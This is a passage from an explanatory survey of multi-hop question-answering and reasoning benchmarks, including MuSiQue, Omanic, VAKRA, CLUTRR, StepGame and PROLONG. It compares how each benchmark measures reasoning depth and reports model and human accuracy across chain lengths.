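6. **Add distractors.** Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. The distractors are paragraphs that answer other single-hop questions in the collection, so a model cannot spot the useful ones by their style or subject.
7. **Merge.** Crowd workers saw the single-hop questions and how they connected, and wrote one question that used them all. The researchers tried out 100 workers and kept 17.

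The fourth step produces six shapes. Each letter below is one single-hop question, and an arrow means that the next question needs its answer.

| Hops | Shape | Depth | Example, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A → B | 2 | Who succeeded Namibia's first president? |
| 3 | A → B → C | 3 | Which currency do people use in the place where Billy Giles died? |
| 3 | A → C, B → C | 2 | When did the company that gave McDonaldization its name first open in Horndean's country? |
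| 4 | A → B → C → D | 4 | The question about Napoleon and Vienna |
| 4 | A → C, B → C, C → D | 3 | The question about Germans in a former colony |
| 4 | A → B → D, C → D | 3 | When did the people who captured Malakoff reach the region that contains Philipsburg? |

Only one question shape in MuSiQue has a reasoning depth of four. In the other four-hop shapes, the reader can look up two of the facts in either order. So a plot of scores against the number of hops mixes questions of different depths at three hops and at four.

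### Did the method work?

Trivedi and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on 20,000 questions from each of three datasets and had the same crowd workers answer 125 questions from each. The figures are answer F1 scores.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Best model | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| Gap between them | 9.6 | 3.4 | 28.2 |
| Model that reads only one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
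| Disconnected reasoning (DiRe) | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

On MuSiQue, the gap between people and models is about three times as wide as on HotpotQA, and the one-paragraph reader scores half as high. By these measures, MuSiQue is much harder, and much harder to solve through shortcuts.

Part of the second improvement, though, comes from the first. When the model behind the DiRe row could connect the facts, it scored 74.9 on HotpotQA, 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue. Disconnected reasoning could therefore account for 92% of its score on HotpotQA and 80% on each of the other two. By that measure, MuSiQue is no better than 2WikiMultiHopQA, which fits the later finding that models still answer most MuSiQue questions after the evidence for a hop is deleted.

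The MuSiQue paper repeated its filter on the finished validation questions, using models trained on MuSiQue itself, and found that 79.0% of the second questions would have passed, up from 26.5% originally. But if each of the three links in a four-hop chain had an independent 79% chance of passing, only about half of those chains would force a model to use every link.

Removing one step of the construction at a time shows how much each contributes. Without the filter on links, the one-paragraph reader's F1 rose from 32.0 to 59.2. With a random split between training and test sets, it rose to 85.1, and a model that was not given the question scored 69.5, presumably because the same answers and paragraphs appeared in its training data. The distractors matter too. On HotpotQA, a model given the paragraphs without the question identified the supporting ones with an F1 of 67.6, while the same kind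 of model scored zero on MuSiQue.

A stricter version of the dataset, MuSiQue-Full, pairs each question with an unanswerable copy, as the same researchers had done earlier with HotpotQA. The one-paragraph reader scored 2.3 on these pairs, and the best model scored 34.8. These scores are stronger evidence of resistance to shortcuts than anything in the table, because a model that skips a hop does not detect when the evidence for that hop is missing.

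Trivedi and colleagues also report scores by number of hops for two models. One splits the question into single-hop questions and answers them in order. Its F1 was 57.9 at two hops, 47.9 at three and 28.1 at four. The other reads everything at once, and its F1 stayed around 42 at every length. The calculation above predicts a constant score for a model that skips to the last step, since *r* does not depend on *k*. But the score could also stay constant because the longer questions happen to be easier in some other way. MuSiQue gives no direct way to check this, because it never includes the same chain at two lengths. To keep the questions varied, the researchers removed every shorter question that formed part of a longer one.

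### Adding steps to existing questions

The 2020 paper *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, which combines Wikipedia articles with facts from the knowledge base Wikidata. Programs generate the questions from templates and logical rules, so the dataset can include the path of facts from question to answer. *Locate Then Ask* (2022) reports that 2WikiMultiHopQA questions take two to four hops, with the supporting facts spread over two to four paragraphs.

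The four-paragraph questions require more look-ups than the others, but their reasoning chains are not much longer. *Decomposing Complex Questions Makes Multi-Hop QA Easier and More Interpretable* (2021) lists four types of question, including "bridge-comparison". A bridge-comparison question might ask whether the directors of two films come from the same country. The reader looks up two directors and then two countries, but each country depends on only one earlier look-up. The deepest questions in the dataset therefore require two dependent look-ups followed by a comparison.

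Another way to add depth is to put a calculation at the end of an existing question. *MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024) extends 462 two-hop questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue using 97 templates. One original question asks when the father of Louis XIV was born. The extended version asks for the date three weeks later, so the answer changes from 27 September 1601 to 18 October 1601. Other templates ask for the first letter of a person's name or require common sense.

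The templates produced 4,487 questions. Annotators checked 1,408 of them, corrected 408 and found 81 with problems they could not fix. The final human-checked set has 1,118 questions. People averaged an exact match of 84.3% on a sample of 150. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, answered every sub-question correctly for only 38.7% of the questions.

Since the answer is no longer in the text, a model cannot score by copying a likely-looking phrase. It can still skip a hop by matching entity types, for instance if the text contains only one full date. Unlike the first two steps, the extra step needs arithmetic or spelling and no new document. A lower score on the extended question might therefore reflect weak arithmetic as much as greater depth.

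MoreHopQA has an advantage over MuSiQue. Schnitzler and colleagues tested models on both the original question and its extension, so the depth increases by one step while the topic and most of the wording stay the same.

*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) describes two newer sets, HotpotQA-Long and 2Wiki-Long, which reach five hops. For HotpotQA-Long, a program starts from the two pages of an existing bridge question and follows Wikipedia's links until it has three to five pages. A language model then writes a question that may name only the starting point. The researchers removed a question if an ordinary word-matching search on the question alone returned the last passage in its top ten results.

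That filter blocks the shortcut of jumping straight to the end, but it does not test whether the middle hops are necessary. HotpotQA-Long has 100 test questions at each length. 2Wiki-Long has 170 three-hop chains, 45 four-hop chains and only 12 five-hop chains, because it accepts a chain only if every relation has a single answer and no entity repeats. With 12 questions, one more correct answer raises the score by about eight points.

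### Four hops with a score for each step

A final answer does not show which step of a reasoning chain failed. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) therefore records the sub-question and answer for each step of 967 four-hop test questions. The questions began as two-hop questions from MuSiQue, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 added two more steps based on Wikidata, at least one of them mathematical. Ten trained students spent about 300 hours checking the results.

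One question involves the author of the play *Candida*. The reader finds that Bernard Shaw wrote it and that he was a citizen of Ireland. Separately, the reader calculates that there are 35 ways to choose a committee of three from seven candidates. The last step is to name the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968, which is Fine Gael. This question has four hops and a depth of three.

The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy when it chose from four options, first for each sub-question and then for the whole question.

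| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | 85.6% | 87.0% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 49.2% |
| With written reasoning | 93.8% | 95.7% | 92.7% | 79.6% | 70.8% |

Accuracy stays level for three steps and then drops. Gu and colleagues tested how much of the drop comes from earlier mistakes. Averaged over several models answering without written reasoning, the error rate at step 4 was 33.0% when the models had to rely on their own earlier answers and 28.3% when they were given the correct ones. Earlier mistakes therefore account for 4.7 points of the error rate, and the rest comes from the fourth question itself.

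Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that later hops are inherently more fragile. The *Candida* example suggests a simpler reason, which is that the last question in a chain is often the hardest. The first question in that example is who wrote a play, while the last requires a subtraction and the founding dates of Irish parties. To separate the effects of position and difficulty, a researcher would have to put the same kind of question at different positions in the chain.

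Even when models knew the facts, having answered all four sub-questions correctly, they got only about 60% of the full questions right without written reasoning. Written reasoning added 21.9 points on these questions, but none on questions where the models had got three of the sub-questions wrong.

Every Omanic question has four hops, so the benchmark can show where in a four-hop chain a model fails, but not how accuracy changes with chain length. Gu and colleagues list chains of six or eight hops as future work.

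### Chains through whole novels

*NOVELHOPQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of hops and the amount of text independently. It uses excerpts of about 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens from 83 public-domain novels, with 1,000 questions for each number of hops from one to four.

To build a question, a program picks a paragraph that mentions a keyword (a central character, place or object), and GPT-4o writes a question about it. The program then finds another paragraph that contains both this keyword and a new one drawn from the text so far. GPT-4o rewrites the question so that it needs both paragraphs, and the process repeats for up to four hops. The distractors are the rest of the story, because the text is continuous prose by one writer.

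The table shows the average accuracy of seven models, all of which wrote out their reasoning.

| Text supplied | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant paragraphs | 94.2% | 93.8% | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| 64,000 tokens | 86.4% | 79.5% | 77.1% | 73.8% |
| 128,000 tokens | 81.7% | 73.5% | 72.0% | 68.9% |

Three extra hops lower the score by one point when the input contains only the relevant paragraphs, and by about thirteen when it contains the long excerpts. Most of the loss therefore comes from finding the paragraphs, as it did in HoVer, and very little from combining them.

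Gupta and colleagues' choice of questions strengthens this effect. After collecting the scores in the first row, they discarded every question that any of the seven models had missed. The lower rows therefore cover only questions that all seven could answer when given the right paragraphs. Because this leaves out questions whose reasoning was too hard for even one model, the final benchmark is a good test of reading long texts but a weak test of reasoning depth.

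The depth of the questions is also uncertain. Ten students judged that about 95% of the questions at each length needed exactly the stated number of steps. But every paragraph in a chain mentions the same first keyword, so a reader who searches for that keyword can find the paragraphs in any order. The number of hops here is the number of paragraphs to combine, and nothing in the procedure makes one paragraph depend on another.

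### Hard questions of unknown depth

Some of the hardest question sets in current use test agents that search the web. OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Google's FRAMES has 824 questions, and *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that each question draws on two to fifteen Wikipedia articles.

MuSiQue questions have at most four hops. FRAMES questions can require up to fifteen articles, but the number of articles doesn't measure the length of a reasoning chain. For example, finding the highest of fifteen mountains requires an article on each one, but no lookup depends on the result of another. Neither FRAMES nor BrowseComp sets the number of hops in advance.

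*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (2024), which introduced FRAMES, reports that a model's accuracy on its questions rose from 40.8% when it answered in a single step to 66% when it searched repeatedly. The gain might come from following reasoning chains, or from collecting more of the articles that a question mentions.

BrowseComp scores rose quickly in 2026. Steel.dev, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, listed GPT-5.5 at 84.4% on its *BrowseComp* page earlier in the year. In October, GPT-5.6 Sol was first on a Steel.dev ranking with 92.2%, and the newer GPT-6 Astra was second. As single agents, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4% and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8%.

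These impressive results show that current agents can carry out long, difficult searches. The results cannot be placed on a curve of accuracy against depth, because nobody knows how many dependent steps each correct answer took. The score also depends on the set-up around the model. Claude Opus 4.8 got 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% as several agents working together. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, measures this effect by running BrowseComp with different search providers and limits on the number of searches. Its best result in August 2026 was 89.0%, for Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of search.

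### Separating search from reasoning

In *AgentHop*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out that BrowseComp and similar tests score only the final result, so a developer cannot tell whether an agent missed the evidence or misunderstood it. Their benchmark has 1,011 multiple-choice questions about computer science papers. An agent starts from one paper and can follow references, search by keyword and read sections, within limits on tokens, turns and tool use.

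Each model gets two scores. *Paper recall* is the share of questions for which the agent read part of every paper it needed. *Conversion* is the share of those questions that it then answered correctly.

On questions that need two papers, Kimi-K2.5 found both papers in 56.9% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in 52.1%. When they found both, Kimi answered 50.4% of the questions correctly and Gemma 86.1%. Kimi's main problem is combining the evidence, while Gemma's is finding it.

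Conversion does not measure reasoning alone, because an agent may already know the answer. GPT-5.3 codex got 48.6% of the questions right with no tools, compared with 25% for random guessing and 82.5% with all the tools.

A question has depth one if the starting paper cites the paper the agent needs, and depth two if the agent has to pass through a paper in between. This gives four groups of questions, and the table shows accuracy for three of the 19 models.

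| | One paper, depth 1 | One paper, depth 2 | Two papers, depth 1 | Two papers, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 90 | 478 | 396 | 47 |
| GPT-5.3 codex | 94.4% | 78.0% | 85.4% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 73.3% | 53.8% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.2% | 56.3% | 72.7% | 70.2% |

The second step lowers GPT-5.3 codex's score by 16 points when the question needs one paper and by less than 5 when it needs two. This difference may be real, or it may be noise, since the last group has only 47 questions and an uncertainty of about 9 points either way. The groups also contain different questions, so they may differ in more than depth.

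An agent can sometimes skip the intermediate paper by searching for keywords in the target's title or abstract. When Park and colleagues removed the search tool, the three models they tested lost between 3 and 10 points, so most of their success came from following references. The test still stops at two steps, so it is no deeper than HotpotQA. The newest models evaluated on it, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are older than those at the top of the BrowseComp ranking.

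### Chains of database calls

*VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) has the longest chains of any of these agent benchmarks whose hops are recorded. Its agents answer questions by calling programs that search databases on 62 subjects, from airlines to Shakespeare. In the multi-hop part, the result of one call supplies the input for the next, and the chains have two to five hops. The agent is not told how many hops a question has.

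The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 70.4% on questions that need a single call and 52.4% on the multi-hop questions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 60.3% and 36.9%. Naik and colleagues report that accuracy kept falling as the chains got longer, and that every model except GPT-5.5 lost over half its accuracy.

That finding is based on very few long chains. The 869 multi-hop test questions need 2.04 calls on average. If each needs at least two, at most 39 can need three or more, and these have to cover three, four and five hops. A drop of more than half at three hops is probably too large to be chance alone, but the scores at four and five hops may come from only a handful of questions each.

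The records of the agents' calls show more about what went wrong. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 1.13 calls on multi-hop questions, so it usually stopped after the first one, much like a model that has learned a routine of fixed length. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 8.15 calls and still failed on most questions. GPT-5.5 chose the right value from one result to use in the next call in 59.9% of cases, and Llama did so in 7.7%. Naik and colleagues conclude that models mostly know how to call the programs but make mistakes when interpreting the results.

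A language model wrote VAKRA's multi-hop questions by merging single-hop ones, and three annotators rated 87% of a sample of 60 as high quality. Merging can leave part of the chain out of the final wording. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), a test of whether search agents decline questions that have no answer, checks for this. An AI reviewer counts only the hops that the final question requires, even if the path used to build it was longer. Without such a check, a question built from five facts may be counted as five hops deep when it requires only three.

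### The benchmarks side by side

The second column gives the longest chain in which each look-up depends on the one before.

| Benchmark | Longest chain | Is the depth known? | Does it vary while the rest stays the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 4 | Yes, but models can skip some links | No, each length has different questions |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 2 | Yes, with the same weakness | No, more articles means another type of question |
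| MoreHopQA | 2, plus a calculation | Yes | Nearly, but the added step is of another kind |
| HotpotQA-Long, 2Wiki-Long | 5 | Yes, if every hop is necessary | No, each length has different questions |
| Omanic | 4 | Yes, step by step | No, every question has four hops |
| NovelHopQA | Unknown | Only the number of paragraphs | Partly, since the length of the text is fixed separately |
| FRAMES | Unknown | Only the number of articles | No |
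| BrowseComp | Unknown | No | No |
| AgentHop | 2 | Yes, but a keyword search can skip a step | Partly, with very uneven groups |
| VAKRA | 5 | Yes, if the wording keeps every hop | No, and few chains are longer than two |

MuSiQue and Omanic record the parts of every question, which would allow a better comparison of chain lengths. A researcher could ask for the answer to the first two parts of a chain, then the first three, then all four, and so test each length on the same facts and text. The steps would still differ in difficulty, as Omanic's fourth step shows, and someone would have to write a natural question for each length.

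## What does the CLUTRR benchmark of family stories show?

The benchmarks in the table above are built from existing text or databases, so they are limited to the chains those sources contain. For CLUTRR, a program picks the chain first, and people then write the wording. A model reads the story and must name an unstated relation between two members of an invented family. The researcher sets *k*, the number of facts that lead to the answer.

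### How the program makes a story

Sinha and colleagues wrote sixteen rules, each of which combines two relations into one. For example, a parent's parent is a grandparent, and a sibling's child is a niece or nephew. The program then makes a story in four steps:

1. It invents a family with random marriages and children, and applies the rules until it has listed every relation that follows from them.
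2. It picks one of these relations at random as the answer.
3. It replaces the answer with two facts that imply it under one of the rules, then replaces one of those with two more, and continues until it has *k* facts. Logicians call this *backward chaining*.
4. It turns the facts into a story, using paraphrases by crowd workers.

The workers saw the facts and the conclusion, and had to write a story that mentioned every fact but not the conclusion. Other workers reviewed the stories, and only the 79% that every reviewer accepted went into the benchmark. For stories with more than three facts, the program joins several paraphrases and fills in new names from a list of 300.

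The model receives two names rather than a written question and chooses their relation from a fixed list, so question wording cannot give away the answer.

### A story with four facts

In one sample story, Celina visits her sister Fran, who is Bethany's daughter. Ronald, Samuel's son, likes to visit his aunt Bethany. The model has to work out that Celina is Samuel's niece.

The program could have built this chain by starting from "Celina is Samuel's niece" and replacing it with "Bethany is Samuel's sister" and "Celina is Bethany's daughter". It could then have replaced the first of these with "Ronald is Samuel's son" and "Bethany is Ronald's aunt", and the second with "Fran is Bethany's daughter" and "Celina is Fran's sister", which gives four facts.

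A reader has to undo these replacements, which takes three inferences in the right order. Someone who follows the story from the beginning learns that Celina is Bethany's daughter, and then that she is Ronald's cousin, but CLUTRR has no "cousin" relation. The reader has to work out separately that Bethany is Samuel's sister, and then combine this with the fact that Celina is Bethany's daughter.

Those two results do not depend on each other, so the story has four facts but a reasoning depth of only two. Sinha and colleagues call *k* the number of reasoning steps, but it is the number of facts. A story with ten facts always takes nine inferences. If the rules allow a convenient grouping, a reader can make them in as few as four rounds, because each round can at best halve the number of facts.

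Readers can also see where the paraphrases were joined. In the sample story, Samuel's son "entered rehab for the ninth time at the age of thirty", and the same words describe Charles's son Christopher in one of the two-fact samples. A long CLUTRR story therefore contains sentences that people wrote, but no person would have written the whole story.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar material

Sinha and colleagues designed the test stories to differ from the training stories in wording, in the combination of rules and in length.

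To test new wording, the researchers kept 20% of the paraphrases out of training and built the test stories from those. To test new combinations of rules, they held back 10% of the combinations of three or more facts. They kept every combination of two facts in training, because each is a single rule that a model could not learn without seeing it. To test longer chains, they trained models on stories with two and three facts and tested them on every length from two to ten. A second version added four-fact stories to the training. There were 5,000 training stories and 100 test stories for each length, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times with new stories.

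When a model learns only from these stories, every correct answer on a longer one counts as depth extrapolation.

The three kinds of novelty overlap. A ten-fact test story is longer than any training story, has unfamiliar wording, and almost certainly requires an unfamiliar combination of rules. Comparing lengths helps separate length from wording only because even the two-fact test stories use unfamiliar paraphrases.

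### The 2019 results

Most of the models that Sinha and colleagues tested received the story as text. These included BERT and several recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. For comparison, the researchers also trained a *graph attention network*, which received the facts as a graph, with people as points and relations as the links between them, so it did not have to extract the facts from text.

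Every model's accuracy fell steadily as *k* rose. Adding four-fact stories to the training data helped all the models, and the graph network most.

The text models made many errors even on stories of the lengths they were trained on. After training on clean stories with two and three facts, the graph network answered all the test stories of those lengths correctly. The best text model, BERT with an added recurrent layer, got 67% right, and BERT without that layer got 37%.

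The researchers then repeated the length experiment with only a fifth of the paraphrases, using the same ones in training and testing. The held-out combinations of rules and the longer chains were still new to the models, but the text models now did about as well as the graph network. Familiar sentences would not have helped them if they had been unable to combine the rules, so their main weakness compared with the graph network was extracting facts from unfamiliar sentences.

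That conclusion is limited because the stories use so few paraphrases that a model can learn to match a fixed sentence to a fixed relation, which takes little reading comprehension. The experiment also explains only the gap between the two kinds of model. It does not explain why the graph network, which did not have to read the stories, also lost accuracy on longer chains.

Li and Minervini (2022), in *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories*, found that this second weakness depends on the type of model. They gave each model the facts directly and trained it on two to four at a time. When tested on ten facts, the graph attention network scored 45.9%, the best of five graph networks scored 61.7%, and the best recurrent network scored 92.4%. The recurrent network received the facts as an ordered list, so it could update a running result as it moved along the chain. Li and Minervini warn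 that such models are very sensitive to that order.

CLUTRR can also add facts that the answer does not need. When Sinha and colleagues added a second, longer route between the two people, the graph network's accuracy fell from 100% to 24%, though it reached 98% once its training included such stories. Several text models did better with the extra sentences. One recurrent network's accuracy rose from 58% to 76%, perhaps because the additions contained hints such as a person's gender. Some of the text models' correct answers may therefore have come from cues in the language rather than from the chain.

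### Perfect combining, imperfect reading

Newer systems have largely solved the half of the task that involves combining facts. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained a small module that keeps a yes-or-no entry for every possible relation between every two people in a story. The module learns a table of rules from two-fact stories and applies it repeatedly to fill in new entries.

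Given the stories' graphs, the module answered 1,039 of 1,048 test stories correctly, including all 826 with five to ten facts. Before settling on the final design, Mohsenvand had scored four earlier versions on the same test stories, with results between 6.7% and 98.8%, so the score is not a clean test of a finished system. It still shows that a model can learn exact rules from two-fact stories and apply them to stories with ten facts.

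Mohsenvand then replaced the graphs with the stories' text. Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, read each story and named the relation between people mentioned close together. It got 88.6% of the stated relations right, but it also named a relation for 31% of the pairs that the story does not relate. When the module received these readings as plain yes-or-no entries, it answered only 34.6% of the stories correctly. The language model alone got 33.3% by reasoning step by step.

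The score rose to 56.5% when the module used the language model's confidence in each reading. Training a small connecting component on the stories' answers raised it further, to 64.6%. Better reading can explain only part of that last gain, because the trained component named fewer of the stated relations correctly than the language model had. It had learned to use some relation names in place of others, in a way that still led to the right answer when the rule table was applied.

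Reading errors alone can make accuracy fall with length. If a model reads each fact correctly 88.6% of the time, independently of the others, it reads all the facts correctly in 62% of four-fact stories and 30% of ten-fact stories. Even a model that reasoned perfectly would appear to get worse as chains grew longer. In CLUTRR, a longer chain always means more sentences to read, so researchers cannot use a curve of accuracy against *k* to separate reading errors from reasoning errors unless they also supply the graphs.

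### How current language models do

Unlike the models tested on CLUTRR in 2019, large language models are usually given no training stories, and they already know that a sister's daughter is a niece. The longest reasoning chain in their training data is also unknown, so their scores are not a strict test of whether they can solve longer chains than they were trained on.

*Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on stories with two to ten facts. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.2% at its medium reasoning setting and 28.6% at its minimal setting. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 47.9% when asked directly and 61.7% when the researchers gave it worked examples and took the most common of five answers.

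GPT-5 read the same sentences at both settings, so the 45-point difference suggests that the minimal setting left it unable to do much of the combining. Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Less but Sufficient*. They gave seven open language models all the facts of each story as a list, so that there was no prose to interpret, and had them answer without a reasoning phase. The models averaged only 53.0%, so reading is not the only weakness of models that answer at once.

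Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, report scores by length. Both models below wrote out their reasoning. In the second row, GPT-5.4 only extracted the facts, and a program combined them using a table of rules. In the third, a program checked each step of the model's reasoning against the same table, corrected the steps that broke a rule, and had the model continue from there.

| | 2–3 facts | 4–5 facts | 6–7 facts | 8–10 facts |
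|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.2% | 78.1% | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4 extracts, program combines | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.8% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.4 reasons, program corrects | 92.6% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 75.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8% | 74.2% | 64.9% | 56.9% |

A test limited to two or three facts would have covered only the first column, where GPT-5.4 looks close to reliable. Its score there corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5% per fact. At that rate, it would score about 81%, 74% and 66% in the other three columns. Its actual scores are a few points lower in each, so its accuracy falls slightly faster than it would if the accuracy per fact stayed constant.

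The second and third rows help locate the errors. Correcting the rule violations recovers 15 of the 40 points that GPT-5.4 loses on the longest stories, so some of its mistakes come from combining facts incorrectly. But the answers to a quarter of those stories are still wrong after the program has corrected every step it can check. Chen and Ma attribute the extraction method's growing losses to misread facts, which accumulate in longer stories.

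Zhang and colleagues found something similar with GPT-5. When the model only extracted the facts and an exact solver did the rest, the score was 72.3%, about the same as the 73.2% GPT-5 scored alone. At its medium setting, GPT-5's remaining errors seem to come mostly from misreading the stories or from faults in the stories.

None of these models is among the newest. Later ones may well score higher, although faults in the test would limit any model's score.

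### Answers that are open to dispute

In one five-fact sample, Ira takes his niece April fishing, and April is the daughter of Claudine and Damion. CLUTRR's answer is that Ira is Claudine's brother. But Ira could equally be Damion's brother, and so Claudine's brother-in-law, an answer that CLUTRR would mark wrong.

The problem comes from the rules. Under one of the sixteen, the uncle of one's child is one's brother, and under another, the grandparent of one's child is one's parent. Both leave out the other parent's family. Sinha and colleagues chose fixed rules so that every chain would have a single answer. Their list of 22 relations includes "brother-in-law" and "sister-in-law", but no rule produces either.

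Other researchers have found faults of several kinds:

- Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning from Text*, judged 16 of 400 stories wrong in a revised version of CLUTRR, which is 4%.
- Zhang and colleagues found stories with more than one possible answer, and others whose recorded answer was wrong or incomplete.
- The nine stories that Mohsenvand's module missed are ones in which the benchmark's own rules lead to two different relations.

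The trained annotators who had unlimited time, however, matched the recorded answer for every story they saw, with up to six facts, so people can evidently learn the intended conventions. The faults probably cause a small share of GPT-5's errors, but nobody has counted how many of the 27% they explain. The faults may also exaggerate the fall in accuracy as stories get longer, since each added fact is another chance for a misleading sentence or an ambiguous relation.

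### One path, one subject, ten facts

Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *When No Paths Lead to Rome*, argue that CLUTRR tests only one simple form of reasoning. Every rule combines the relation from one person to a second with the relation from the second to a third, and gives the relation from the first to the third. To solve a story, a system only has to find the path of relations that connects the two people in the question and merge neighbouring relations until one remains. Some of the most accurate systems have this procedure built in, so their high scores do not show that they could learn any other kind of reasoning.

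Das and colleagues built a benchmark, NoRA, in which facts away from the path also matter. Suppose that John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve. Under NoRA's rules, anyone with a schoolmate is underage, and underage children live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome. The path from Mary to Rome goes only through John, but without the fact about Eve we couldn't infer that John lives with his mother.

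Researchers trained models on problems with at most two off-path facts and a reasoning depth of at most six. The strongest type was the *edge transformer*, which keeps track of every pair of people or things. One version scored 88.5% on new problems of similar difficulty, 74.1% on deeper ones, and 6.0% on problems with three or more off-path facts.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 received the full list of rules in its prompt. It was almost perfect when every fact lay on the path, but it solved none of the problems with three off-path facts and a depth of seven. That model dates from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

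NoRA also shows how easily a test can mismeasure the effect of depth. At first, one version of the edge transformer did almost as well at a depth of twelve as at seven, but the problems were randomly sampled, and the deep ones tended to be easier in other ways, such as by having few off-path facts. When Das and colleagues compared problems with similar amounts of ambiguity and of going back and forth along the path, another version's accuracy fell from over 80% at a depth of four to between about 20% and 60% at a depth of six.

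The objection limits what a high CLUTRR score means, but CLUTRR can still be used to study chain length. A chain is a path, so studying the effect of chain length requires a test made of chains. NoRA also lacks the human wording that CLUTRR was designed to keep, because its "stories" are lists of facts in a formal notation.

CLUTRR covers only family relationships, and a model's accuracy on them may not carry over to contracts or chemical reactions. Even within that subject, English makes the task easy. Zhang and colleagues wrote 73 similar puzzles in Chinese, which has more than 500 kinship titles and, unlike English, distinguishes a father's brother from a mother's brother.

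The published test also stops at ten facts. Backward chaining could produce longer stories, since the program can keep replacing one fact with two as long as the family is large enough. But longer stories would string together even more unrelated paraphrases, and they would still have the ambiguities of the sixteen rules.

### The same design with positions instead of relatives

StepGame, a 2022 benchmark, applies the idea to spatial relations. Its stories describe the relative positions of lettered objects, and a setting controls how many facts connect the two objects in the question. The answer is either one of eight compass-like directions or "overlap".

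In one sample story, which includes many other facts, D is on top of J, J is directly south-west of S, and A is diagonally above D to the left. The question is where A is relative to S. A reader can treat each fact as a move of one square on a grid. From S, one square diagonally down and left leads to J, one square up leads to D, and one square diagonally up and left leads to A. A is therefore two squares to the left of S and one square above it, so the answer is "top left".

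A reader can add the moves in a StepGame story in any order, but the order of family relations matters, because a brother's daughter is not a daughter's brother. StepGame's *k* therefore measures how many facts a model has to find and add up, and is an even weaker measure of reasoning depth than CLUTRR's *k*.

Zhang and colleagues tested models on 1,000 stories at each of three lengths:

| | 3 facts | 4 facts | 10 facts |
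|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.6% | 60.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 44.7% | 40.9% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 89.1% | 88.2% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5 (medium) extracts, program combines | 89.2% | 93.3% | 87.8% |

GPT-5 at its medium setting loses only about eight points when the number of facts rises from three to ten. GPT-4o, an older model without a separate reasoning phase, loses more than thirty.

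In the last row, accuracy rises by four points when the story gets one fact longer. The same happened with every other model that Zhang and colleagues combined with their program, so the three-fact stories must be harder for some reason other than length. Wrong labels are a likely cause. Yang, Ishay and Lee found 107 faulty items among the first 1,000 in StepGame. If the three-fact stories have a similar share of faulty items, even a perfect system would score about 89% on them, which is what GPT-5 scored.

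## What do tests with long chains and little variety of language show?

Unlike CLUTRR, which uses human wording, some benchmarks consist entirely of program-generated text, so their chains can be almost any length. Accuracy usually falls as chains grow, but the length at which it starts to fall depends heavily on the model, how much it is allowed to write, and what counts as a step.

### From toy stories to formal proofs

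bAbI, a set of toy tasks from 2015, includes questions that need one, two or three facts from a short generated story about people who walk between rooms and carry things. RuleTaker (2020) and ProofWriter (2021) use facts and rules in simple English instead. In a problem of this kind, Anne is kind, all kind people are young, and all young people are quiet, so it takes two steps to show that Anne is quiet. The program records the depth of each proof, which lets researchers train a model on shallow proofs and test it on deeper ones.

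PrOntoQA (2023) uses invented categories, so that a model cannot rely on what it knows about real ones, and checks each step of the model's written proof. A later version, PrOntoQA-OOD (for "out of distribution"), tests models on proofs that differ from the worked examples in the prompt, such as longer proofs.

All these proofs are short by current standards. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) point out in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* that ProofWriter and PrOntoQA both stop at five steps. Models of the time had difficulty with proofs of that length, but current models rarely fail on them.

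### Proofs up to 22 levels deep

Al-Negheimish and colleagues built PROLONG, a benchmark whose proofs go more than four times as deep. They wrote the problems in Prolog, a logic programming language, because English can be ambiguous and a model may answer from general knowledge when a text is about familiar things.

One of their examples, put into English, is about access to a company's computer systems. Employees may use a system if they have approval for it and have completed security training. Approval requires an authorised system and a verified employee. Verification requires a background check, and the background check requires a confirmed identity. The facts are that the HR portal is an authorised system, that Alice has completed the training, and that her identity is confirmed. To find out whether Alice may use the portal, a reader works backwards through four rules, each depending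 on the next, so the depth is four. The test problems have the same form but use meaningless names such as *p* and *o1*.

A program builds each problem backwards from its conclusion:

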